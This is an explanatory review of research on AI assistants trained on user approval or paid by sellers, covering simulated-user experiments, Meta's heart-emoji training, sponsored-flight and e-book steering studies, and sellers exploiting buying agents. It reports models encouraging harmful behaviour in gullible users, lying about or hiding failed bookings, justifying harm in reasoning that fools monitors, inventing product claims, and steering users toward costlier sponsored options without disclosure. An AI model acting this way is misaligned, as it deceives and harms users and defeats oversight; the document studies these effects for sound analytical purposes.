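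The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2 percent of users who were gameable and gave everyone else sensible advice. Its average rating rose from 4.30 to 6.50 among gameable users and from 6.79 to 7.14 among the others. Encouraging everyone would have worked poorly, since a model trained only on gameable users got an average rating of 1.42 from the rest. In one comparison, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife asked for help with his anger. The model suggested looking for the causes of his stress when his profile described him as receptive to feedback, but told him to yell more often when it described him as susceptible to suggestion.

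The word "gullible" might have made gameable users easy to identify, so Williams and colleagues tried other clues in a population that was half gameable. In one version, users differed only in their favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to exploit this difference faster than it had learned to exploit the descriptions of character. In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It still learned to do so, though less accurately. It behaved harmfully in about 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with the others, the kind of spillover expected from the 42 percent threshold.

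A model trained to identify which users will reward bad advice is similar to a pricing agent that identifies which customers will pay more. Paid raters are harder to exploit this way because a model usually has no information about the person who will score its answer.

### What the tests missed and the safeguards changed

Standard tests barely detected the problem. Williams and colleagues ran two benchmarks for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, and one for toxic language. Training with 2 percent gameable users barely changed the scores. The probability of a toxic completion, for example, went from 0.12 to 0.10. These benchmarks contain no profile of a gullible user, so they don't trigger the behaviour.

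Mixing ordinary safety examples into each round of training did little to reduce harmful encouragement in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data. It did cut the toxicity score to 0.04, so a developer relying on that benchmark would have thought the model had become safer.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, veto harmful conversations before the trained model could learn from them. They tried four versions of this filter, including one with written principles and one that used vetoed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about completed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. When the booking system was down, it told a user who wanted film festival tickets that reading subtitles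 could be tiring, so that user might never discover the outage.

The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In booking and in advice about risky steps, it missed subtle nudges, even though it had access to the tool's error messages and its instructions listed hiding such errors as deception. In therapy and politics, it removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

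Reading the model's reasoning helped only partly. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasons first, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a monitor looking for stated bad intentions would have caught few cases.

Newer tests measure manipulation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. The experiments measure both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions change. The distinction matters because manipulative tactics can fail, and a model can also change someone's mind honestly.

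### Evidence from deployed assistants

Meta has run a live version of this kind of training. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. About one message in a thousand gets one. They trained a model to predict hearts from a million examples, then used its predictions as part of the reward for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to one of three versions:

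| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one. The trained models learned to say goodbye, sometimes when the user wasn't leaving. They also asked about half as many follow-up questions. An early goodbye is much less harmful than encouraging an addiction, but in this randomized test with real users, approval rose while measured helpfulness fell. The model that predicted hearts was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, so it gave little protection against pleasing falsehoods.

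OpenAI has withdrawn overly flattering updates. *Position* (2026), which calls for models optimized for users' well-being, treats this flattery as a predictable result of rewarding short-term approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which a bias toward agreement in people's recorded preferences carries over into the reward and then into the model's behaviour.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest observational study, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It looked for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a fantasy of persecution or scripting all of a user's romantic messages. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

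In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Among users who had apparently been harmed, those who had adopted false beliefs still rated the conversation above average. Those who had acted on Claude's words, for example by sending a message it had drafted, gave much lower ratings, often because they already regretted it. Sharma and colleagues don't know how the same users would have rated a better answer, so the comparison doesn't show that the risky content caused the higher ratings.

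They also tested a preference model, the component that scores answers during training, on 360 prompts written to elicit such behaviour from Claude. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers didn't make harmful ones much more or less common. The preference model had been trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why it didn't favour risky answers as users apparently did, but it didn't correct for the users' preference either.

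### Making users easier to satisfy

In the cases so far, the assistant exploited the user's wishes, which stayed fixed. A system can also raise its score by changing what the user wants.

Suppose a shopping app shows a user a mixture of goods, and the user buys five items a month. If the app pushes one fashion label instead, the user buys four items a month for two months, then develops a taste for the label and buys eight a month. An app rewarded for this month's sales would keep showing the mixture. But over a year the user would buy 60 items from the mixture or 88 from the label, so an app rewarded for annual sales would push the label and change the user's taste.

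Researchers worried about this in recommendation systems before chatbots were common. In 2020, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike described hidden incentives for "auto-induced distributional shift", in which a learning system changes its own future data, for instance by changing its users. Kasirzadeh and Evans called the problem "user tampering" in a 2023 paper on recommenders. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed estimating how a recommender would shift users' preferences and penalizing it for those shifts. Williams and colleagues cite work by Carroll's group and by Kasirzadeh and Evans as empirical evidence that recommenders can acquire such incentives.

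Evidence that language models cause lasting changes in what users value is weaker. Williams and colleagues describe their results as exploiting users' flawed feedback, since the simulated users' values didn't change in a lasting way. They tried rewarding conversations of up to ten steps, where shaping the user should earn more reward, but training became unstable and harm did not increase much. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of distorted values, though their method could detect one only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. Han and colleagues suggest retention, meaning whether users keep coming back, as a future training signal. It would reflect some of the disappointment users feel only later, but it would also reward a system for making people dependent on it.

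Preference change also makes harm harder to measure. Say a user would have paid 30 dollars for a jacket in January, would pay 80 after months of the seller's recommendations, and buys it for 60. The user gains 20 dollars of consumer surplus under the new preferences but loses 30 under the old ones. Willingness to pay can't be used to decide which figure is right, because the seller has changed it.

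### Models trained to win customers

Sellers can also train models on approval, using purchases instead of thumbs-up ratings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. Twenty simulated customers, each with a short biography, compared two pitches for the same product, and training reinforced the pitch that most of them preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, were instructed to stay truthful.

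The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. Those figures come from different training methods, and the first is a gain in head-to-head win rate, in percentage points. The matching results for text feedback, including a repeat with customers described only by traits such as age and income, are:

| Model and customers | Win rate against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresent the product |
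|---|---|---|
| Qwen, biographies | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Llama, biographies | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Qwen, demographic traits | 57.8% | 1.17% → 1.23% |
| Llama, demographic traits | 57.1% | 2.44% → 3.58% |

In one example, the trained model said a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description never mentioned. Misrepresentation rose in every row, but some increases were tiny, such as about three pitches in a thousand for Llama with biographies. El and Zou ran the check three times, and two of the runs gave 2.54 percent both before and after training. The evidence for the bottom row is stronger, since every run after training showed more misrepresentation than any run before it. Greater success also didn't reliably bring more deception, as Qwen gained the most customers in the row where its honesty hardly changed.

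The same training on social media posts raised Qwen's rate of disinformation from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, while Llama's fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent. In election messages, populist rhetoric increased for both models and both kinds of audience. The experiments suggest that rewarding persuasion can increase false claims even when the instructions forbid them, and that the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the audience.

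### Are simulated users too gullible?

Most of this evidence comes from language models playing the users, and they may fall for things that people would not. El and Zou tested part of this objection by showing people pairs of pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, close to the 55.9 percent in simulation. The test provides little evidence of whether people would catch a lie, since few pitches contained one. El and Zou accept that real customers could use outside knowledge to punish invented claims.

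*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who recognised flattery, blamed it on training or on a business decision, and in some cases stopped using the chatbot for anything but practical tasks. Their withdrawal puts some pressure on a company that wants to keep its users, but it may not correct the training. People who stop having personal conversations also stop rating them, so the remaining ratings come from those who enjoy the flattery.

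Scepticism is also less useful when the user can't see the relevant fact, and even a careful user may believe a false claim that a booking went through. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), sellers based on GPT-4o knew the quality of their goods, while buyers learned it only after paying. The sellers misstated quality when buyers' ratings were the only check on them. The paper cites an earlier experiment by Mehta and colleagues in which language-model sellers did the same to human buyers. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human approval learned to mislead human evaluators in lower-stakes tasks.

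The objection is strongest against the rates, because Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, and a booking tool that never works is not typical. Their 2 percent result means that the incentive can remain even if most users are sensible, but it doesn't show how many real users are exploitable or how much they lose. If people hand their shopping to buying agents, as El and Zou point out, the customer will be a language model too, and a simulated customer will be realistic.

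## Recommendations paid for by sellers

An assistant trained on approval has to please its users, even if it does so with bad advice. When a seller or platform pays for each sale, the assistant can also earn money by steering, or directing a user to an option that serves someone else better than it serves the user. Brokers and salespeople on commission have the same incentive, which economists studied long before chatbots gave advice.

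### When a commission outweighs the user's loss

Suppose a travel assistant can recommend either of two equally good flights. One costs 500 dollars, and its airline pays nothing for the booking. The other costs 1,200 dollars, and its airline pays the assistant's owner a commission k. A user who takes the second flight loses d = 700 dollars. If the assistant's objective puts weight w on the commission and 1 − w on the user's loss, it steers whenever

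wk > (1 − w)d, or w > d / (d + k)

| Commission rate | Commission in dollars | Assistant steers if w is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 120 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 240 | 0.74 |

An assistant that weighs both sides equally steers the user only if the commission exceeds the user's loss, which doesn't happen at any of these rates. An assistant rewarded only for commissions has w = 1, and would cost the user $700 to earn $12.

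The airlines decide how much to offer, and the one that charges more can offer more. If carrying a passenger costs either airline 450 dollars, the cheaper one can pay at most 50 dollars for the booking and the other can pay up to 750. The 700-dollar difference equals the user's loss, so the more expensive airline could get any assistant with w above one half to recommend it.

In their influential models of paid advice from around 2010, the economists Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani also assume an adviser who cares partly about commissions and partly about whether the product suits the customer. In one of their 2012 papers, sellers can charge high prices and use them to fund high commissions if customers believe the advice is impartial. If customers are wary, commissions can be useful because they give advisers a reason to find out which product suits each person. In another of their papers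 from that year, a seller with lower costs can afford a higher commission, so commissions sometimes direct customers to the more efficient seller. Neither benefit arises with the two flights, which are equally good and cost the same to provide.

Some human advisers steer clients toward worse products. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) cites a 2017 study by Anagol and colleagues in which insurance agents on commission recommended unsuitable policies that were worse than an available alternative in every respect. It also cites evidence that some advisers buy the same costly products for themselves, so advisers can give biased advice without intending to exploit anyone.

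### What could hold steering back

Sellers who compete by raising commissions make steering worse, but competition between assistants can reduce it. A rival assistant that charged a 50-dollar subscription and recommended the cheaper flight would leave the user 650 dollars better off. But a user who believes the free advice is impartial has no reason to pay for the subscription.

Reputation has a similar weakness, because it depends on users finding out. Suppose a share q of steered users notice and leave, and each departure costs the assistant's owner V in future business. An owner who cares only about money gains from steering if the commission k exceeds qV. With a commission of 120 dollars and future business worth 300 dollars per user, steering is profitable if fewer than 40 percent of steered users notice and leave.

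Disclosure gives users a reason to trust the advice less or compare prices themselves, but it changes nothing if they read the label and follow the recommendation anyway. A legal duty of loyalty to the user would change w directly.

### How language models treat a sponsor's request

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models almost the same choice of flights. A simulated customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model had to recommend either a flight for $500 to $699 or a sponsoring airline's flight for $1,200 to $1,500. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's preference for a particular airline could not explain the results.

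The commercial incentive came from the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to a model. One version asked the model to "prioritize displaying flights from" the sponsors, and the other two were similar. Nobody had trained the models on commissions for this test, so it measures how far they follow instructions to favor sponsors at the user's expense. Training on commissions could produce different and perhaps stronger steering, as training on profit did for the sales agent in *Learning to Sell*.

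Wu and colleagues tested seven kinds of conflict, some of them with fewer models:

| Conflict | Result |
|---|---|
| Recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one at about twice the price | 18 of 23 models chose the sponsored flight more than half the time |
| Book the unsponsored flight the user asked for | Every model sometimes suggested the sponsored one first |
| Describe both flights fairly | No false facts, but Grok 4.1 Fast favoured the sponsored flight about 95% of the time |
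| Say that a suggested flight is sponsored | Models left this out 65% of the time on average |
| Give the sponsored flight's higher price | Models left this out 21% of the time on average |
| Solve a maths problem when a study service is a sponsor | Every model solved it, but 7 of 10 sometimes advertised the service too |
| Advise someone short of money when payday lenders are sponsors | 9 of 10 models suggested the lenders at least 60% of the time |

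In the first test, Grok 4.1 Fast chose the sponsored flight 83 percent of the time, GPT-5.1 50 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus 28 percent. Claude 4.5 Opus was also the model that almost never suggested a payday lender. The models differ so widely that the averages don't reliably show how any one model behaves. Companies have also released newer models since these tests.

The payday loan result is harder to explain as obedience. Under that system prompt, the model was supposed to promote the lenders only when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit, so it could have followed its instructions without mentioning the lenders. Whether a loan would have harmed the user depended on the case. One simulated user needed insulin for a younger brother, and another had just gambled away all their savings.

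The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed wealthy. The rate was 64.1 percent for customers such as neurosurgeons and executives, and 48.6 percent for customers such as warehouse workers and single parents. Letting the models reason before answering raised the rate for the apparently wealthy by 17.5 percentage points and lowered it for the others by 9.0, although the second change was within the margin of error. The effect resembles personalized pricing, since wealthier customers pay more for the same journey even though neither airline has changed its price. Part of the gap may come from the purpose of the trip, however, because the wealthy customers were flying to concerts and holidays while the poorer ones were dealing with emergencies.

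In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues told the models how much money the user had and what commission the website would earn: 1, 10 or 20 percent of the ticket price. They then fitted this formula to the recommendations:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β(c₀ − c₁)/W + γrc₁)

Here c₀ and c₁ are the prices of the cheap and the sponsored flight, W is the user's wealth, r is the commission rate, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A large β means the model steers less when the extra cost is a larger share of the user's wealth, and a large γ means it steers more when the commission is higher. On comparable scales, DeepSeek-R1 had a β of 0.82 and a γ of 0.06, and most other models that reasoned first also responded more to the user's wealth than to the commission.

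An assistant that maximized commissions would recommend the sponsored flight more often at a 20 percent commission than at 1 percent. Most of these models barely did, which looks more like compliance with the sponsor's request than pursuit of the money. The evidence is weaker for models that recommended the sponsored flight nearly every time, because a higher commission had little room to raise their rate. The models complied less often when the user could afford only the cheaper flight, recommending the sponsored one 21 percent of the time on average.

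An operator can shift this balance with another instruction, but not reliably. When told to act only in the customer's interests, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more, often over 90 percent of the time.

### How far persuasion changes what people buy

A bad recommendation costs the user money only if the user follows it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a Kindle book to receive. The researchers marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

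| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Shown first in the chat, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

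Random choice would have given sponsored books a share of about 20 percent. Ranking them high in the search results did not raise their share significantly above that level. Showing them first in the chat raised it significantly, but only by about 7 percentage points, and the two placements did not differ significantly from each other. A high ranking can have a much larger effect on software that buys for a user. The large increase came when the model argued for the sponsored books, and the effect was similar for all five models.

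The experiment shows that readers' choices shifted, but not that readers were worse off. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the others. Participants could take one dollar instead of their book, and those persuaded by a model kept the book about as often as those who had used the search page. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, from roughly a third.

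Greubel and colleagues, at the University of Bayreuth, designed a choice with a right answer. Investors picked between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. One took 2 units from each payment and 9 percent of the final balance, and the other took 6 units and 3 percent. With payments of x, an order fee β and a final charge α, the investor ends up with an amount proportional to

(x − β)(1 − α)

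For payments of 50 units, this gives 43.7 with the first fund and 42.7 with the second. For payments of 100, it gives 89.2 and 91.2. Whatever the index does, the first fund is better for payments below about 67 units and the second is better above that. Economists say the better fund dominates the other. In both examples, choosing the wrong fund reduces the final balance by about 2 percent, which is easy to miss but would matter for someone's retirement savings.

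Among investors who received no advice, 63.7 percent chose the better fund. Other investors could consult a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini or another participant. The researchers told each chatbot which fund to promote and paid each human adviser a commission if the investor chose a particular fund.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the other |
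|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the investor's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

By these figures, the neutral chatbot would improve choices overall only if it promoted the better fund more than about 55 percent of the time. When asked only to identify the better fund, it was right in 99 percent of trials, so its bad advice came from its instructions rather than from trouble with the arithmetic.

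The chatbot was more effective than the human advisers at steering investors in both directions. The gap was smaller, but still present, for a small extra group of people who said they worked as financial advisers. Greubel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot argued more persuasively, but GPT-5 mini, the model that gave the advice, also rated the arguments.

Zac and Gal describe a third experiment in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. They gave 265 participants 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon, and participants kept the item and any money left over. Those who shopped with a chatbot spent more than those who used ordinary search. The increase was largest, at more than one euro, with a version of ChatGPT told to steer them toward expensive items. The clothes chatbot users bought had no better Amazon ratings, although ratings are a rough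 measure of whether an item was worth the extra money.

Standard ChatGPT and Gemini also raised spending, even though no one had told them to and no seller had paid for their advice. Zac and Gal found that the chatbots favoured well-known brands, whereas Amazon's own search favoured best sellers.

### Whether users notice, and whether labels help

In the e-book experiments, a participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and scores were low mainly because most people noticed none. The share who reported some bias was 22.3 percent when the model openly tried to persuade them and 14.6 percent when it hid its intention. Even if everyone who noticed left for good, a commission of 120 dollars would still make steering worthwhile unless each user's future business was worth more than about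 540 dollars with open persuasion or 820 dollars with hidden intention.

Noticing the steering doesn't always protect people either. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues had GPT-4 steer people toward one of two products in a hypothetical purchase (*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, 2024). About 61 percent noticed, a much larger share than in the e-book experiments, perhaps because there were only two products. Reversing the direction of the steering would have changed the choice of about 36 percent of participants. The effect was smaller but still significant among those who had noticed.

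Labels and a warning lowered the share of people choosing sponsored e-books by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from no effect to a cut of about 12 points, and even a 12-point cut would leave sponsored books far more popular than they were with ordinary search. In the Bayreuth experiment, investors using the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice, but they followed the chatbot's advice as closely as other investors followed the neutral chatbot's.

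Neither experiment tested disclosure under the most favorable conditions. Readers lost little by ignoring the "Sponsored" labels, because the sponsored books were as good as the others. Investors knew that the bank had a financial interest, but not which fund would earn it the bonus. A label on a clearly worse product, such as the 1,200-dollar flight, might have a larger effect.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

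Microsoft was already labelling ads in its chatbot when Werner and colleagues wrote in 2024. OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, they were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported ads in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers.

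OpenAI made its main promises before the launch, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). It says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and are always separate and clearly labelled. It promises to keep conversations private from advertisers, never to sell them users' data, and always to offer a way to avoid ads. It also says that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

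OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a test that showed ads to adults on the Free and Go plans but not to subscribers to the more expensive plans. Free users could opt out in exchange for fewer messages a day. OpenAI matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they had interacted with. It excluded users it believed to be under 18 and kept ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

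Payment has since moved closer to a commission. PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US* reports that advertisers, who previously paid only for views, have been able to bid for clicks since May. This gives OpenAI a reason to show ads that people click. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that now interprets the conversation and runs the auctions. If OpenAI keeps its promise, ChatGPT's answers still have w = 0, and the e-book experiments suggest that placement without persuasion changes few choices.

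OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published in September, announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which users can talk to after clicking an ad. This newer format is closer to the conditions in which the models did persuade people. The promise of independence covers ChatGPT's own answers, but a sponsored agent is presumably meant to sell. Users know that a business sponsors the agent. The readers who saw labels and a warning also knew that the chatbot would promote some books, and more than half of them chose a sponsored one.

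In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust. This is weak evidence that the answers are independent of ads, because people can be satisfied with an assistant that steers them. Salvi and colleagues' participants rated the chatbots above the search page even when the chatbots promoted sponsored books. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that users can't check whether OpenAI has tuned answers to favour a product, because they can't see its training data or methods. Outsiders could partly test whether the answers are independent by asking the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads, provided that both use the same model.

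## Exploiting the agents that buy for users

A buying agent that takes no money from sellers can still cost its user money, because sellers and platforms adapt to it. Millions of users may share the same agent, so a seller gains more by exploiting its weakness than by exploiting one shopper's bad habit. The weakness may lie in how the agent learns, what on a page sways its choices, or how well it bargains.

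### Good terms first, bad terms later

A learning algorithm is mean-based if it favours whichever action would have earned the most so far, as many standard algorithms do. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) proved in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* that a seller facing a buyer that uses one can collect almost everything the buyer would be willing to pay. The buyer's value for the item changes from round to round, and the seller never sees it. The same sales scheme works for every distribution of values.

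A version of their example has four buying agents, each of which can buy one item a day for 120 days. Two of them value the item at 1 dollar, one at 2 dollars and one at 4 dollars. The item costs nothing to supply, and the seller can't tell the agents apart. Whether the seller holds the price at 1, 2 or 4 dollars, it earns 4 dollars a day, or 480 dollars in all. The agents would be willing to pay up to 960 dollars in total.

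Now suppose the seller gives the item away for 60 days and then charges 4 dollars:

| Days | Price | Who buys | Seller earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 60 | 0 | All four agents | 0 |
| 61 to 80 | 4 | All four agents | 320 |
| 81 to 120 | 4 | The agents with values of 2 and 4 | 320 |

By day 60, an agent that values the item at 1 dollar has gained 60 dollars from buying. It then loses 3 dollars on each purchase at 4 dollars, but its total from buying stays above zero, its total from not buying, until day 80. The agent that values the item at 2 dollars loses 2 dollars a day and uses up its early gains only on day 120. The seller earns 640 dollars, a third more than at any steady price.

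None of the agents ends with any regret. The three that overpaid finish at zero, the same as if they had never bought, and none of the four would have done better by buying every day.

Under this simple scheme, buyers keep 240 dollars in total, half of what they would keep at a steady price of 1 dollar but as much as at a steady price of 2. The scheme therefore isn't obviously worse for them, and part of the seller's extra revenue comes from additional sales. But Braverman and colleagues show that a seller can add more options, each switching from generous to harsh terms at a well-chosen time, until its revenue approaches the full 960 dollars and the buyers keep almost nothing.

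Forbidding the agent to pay more than the item is worth to its user reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose each agent pays the price it offers, and the seller accepts only offers of at least 2 dollars for the first 40 days and at least 1 dollar after that. The agent whose user values the item at 4 dollars keeps offering 2 dollars to the end, although 1 dollar would be enough from day 41. This is because offering 1 dollar would have earned nothing in the first 40 days, and its total earnings never overtake those from offering 2 dollars. This agent pays 240 dollars and the other three pay 320 between them, so the seller earns 560 dollars, still more than 480.

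### Learning rules that resist

Deng and colleagues proved that an opponent facing a learner with no swap regret can earn no more than it would by committing to a fixed strategy in advance. To see why, take all the rounds in which the learner chose a particular action, and consider the opponent's mixture of moves in them. If the learner has no swap regret, its action was a best response to that mixture. The opponent therefore earned no more in those rounds than it would have by committing to the same mixture from the start.

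*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains the difference by the data each learner uses. A mean-based learner evaluates every action on the whole history, while a learner with no swap regret keeps a separate record for each action it has used. When the second learner switches actions, it starts collecting fresh data, so earlier results don't mask the new action's poor performance.

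This guarantee protects a buyer less when the seller could earn more by commitment. A seller that knew an agent's value could commit to a price just below it and take nearly all the surplus, so the guarantee wouldn't help the buyer. The theorem also assumes that both sides' payoffs are known. In the free-item scheme, the agents' values are private, and the seller earns more than it could at any fixed price even though none of the agents has swap regret.

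Buyers with private values need a stronger property. The agent with a value of 2 dollars finished with nothing, but it would have kept 80 dollars if it had copied the agents with a value of 1 dollar and stopped on day 80. Braverman and colleagues found an improved algorithm that continually compares its results with those it would have got by acting as if it had each lower value. Against buyers that learn this way, the seller can do no better in the long run than charge the best steady price.

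A newer method can adapt any no-regret algorithm. The agent learns a single rule for the values at which its bid should rise, instead of a separate bid for each value. Zhao (2026) proves in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* that if every bidder learns this way, the seller's average revenue can't stay above that of the best one-off auction, even if the seller changes the auction format every round. The result requires that a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and that a bid of zero costs nothing. Most real auctions meet both conditions.

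These guarantees hold only in the long run, and small errors can be expensive before then. Suppose one product is worth a cent more to the user than another, and the seller of the worse one earns a dollar whenever the agent picks it. An agent that picks it half the time has swap regret of only half a cent per round, while the seller collects 50 cents. Hartline gives a game with this structure to show that an opponent can gain a lot even when the learner's regret is tiny.

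Noisy data doesn't necessarily protect the learner either. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent who knows the learning rule can often profit even when the learner's information is noisy. The profit per round shrinks toward zero in these games. Trade is not zero-sum, so the opponent's total profit can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, as it does in the free-item scheme.

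The theorems fit automated bidding for online advertisements best. Braverman and colleagues cite a study by Nekipelov and colleagues, which found that bidding on Microsoft's search engine Bing was largely consistent with no-regret learning. Shopping agents built on language models are harder to classify. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), which is about sellers' agents, notes that these agents store their memory as language and have no compact update rule to analyse. Some agents may not learn at all. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), GPT-4o's bids in a repeated auction were as far from optimal in the last five rounds as in the first five. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may adapt better. Early free offers would not affect an agent that never learns, but that agent would also keep making the same mistakes.

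### Rankings and descriptions that exploit a model's biases

One such mistake is to favour whatever comes first. In the e-book experiments, ranking near the top of the search results barely changed what people chose, but language models react more strongly to position. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* cites the ACES benchmark, in which Claude Sonnet 4 picked a product from the top half of the listings 77 percent of the time.

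In the paper, Felipe Affonso simulated a market in which a platform and six sellers could learn to profit from this. The products' quality ranged from 0.90 down to 0.20, and their fixed prices ranged from 0.49 down to 0.32. Consumer surplus is quality minus price, so the best product left the user 0.41 better off than buying nothing, and the worst left the user 0.12 worse off.

In each of 20,000 rounds, the platform decided how far its ranking should depend on sellers' payments, which products to give a badge, and whether to show a decoy that made another product look good. Each seller decided how much to pay for prominence and how aggressively to tune its product description, for instance with keywords or a flattering reference price. All of them used Q-learning to raise their own profit, and they never communicated. Affonso ran each version of the market 100 times:

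| Who learned | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, with products ranked by quality | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

If the two effects were independent, they would add up to a loss of 17.4 percent. The actual loss is more than twice that, because the platform's ranking determines whether the sellers' efforts help or hurt. When the platform ranks by quality, the best products occupy the visible places, where a tuned description works best. Their sellers also earn the most per sale, so they have the most to spend on descriptions, and the tuning pushes the agent toward good products. When the platform ranks by payment, a seller of poor goods can buy a visible place and tune its description there. The worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5 to 18.6 percent.

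"More than double" can exaggerate how much the sellers add. Users lose ten percentage points more when sellers also learn than when only the platform does. The rest of the gap arises because the calculation for independent effects includes a benefit from the sellers that exists only when the ranking is honest.

Affonso also fixed the ranking rule and let only the sellers learn. Their learning helped users as long as payments made up no more than two thirds of the ranking score, but reduced consumer surplus by 69 percent when the ranking depended on payments alone. The tests don't show where between those points the effect reverses.

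The size of the harm depends heavily on assumptions about the buying agent, which was a formula and not a live language model. It scored each product as

0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses

and was more likely to choose products with higher scores. The first place in the ranking earned a bonus of 1.30, a badge 1.20, a decoy 0.40, and each of three levels of description tuning up to 0.50. On quality and price alone, the best product outscored the worst by only about 0.05. First place therefore multiplied a product's odds of selection by about 3.7 compared with fourth place, whereas replacing the worst product with the best multiplied them by less than 1.06.

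Affonso chose the position bonuses to match ACES and similar tests of language models, but the badge bonus comes from marketing studies of badges on shopping platforms. With an agent that chose based only on quality and price, the extra harm from joint learning fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7. Removing the position bias alone would eliminate most of the harm, so a newer model without that bias could be much harder to exploit.

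The market also lacks some ordinary restraints, since sellers can't cut prices to win customers and users never leave a platform that serves them badly. But checking the agent's work only partly protects users. When they overrode half of its choices, they still lost 15 percent of their surplus.

"Collusion" describes this conduct only loosely, because the platform and the sellers each profit from the agent's bias whatever the other does. Nobody has to resist undercutting a rival, so the conduct is more stable than a price cartel. It also would not meet a legal test for coordination.

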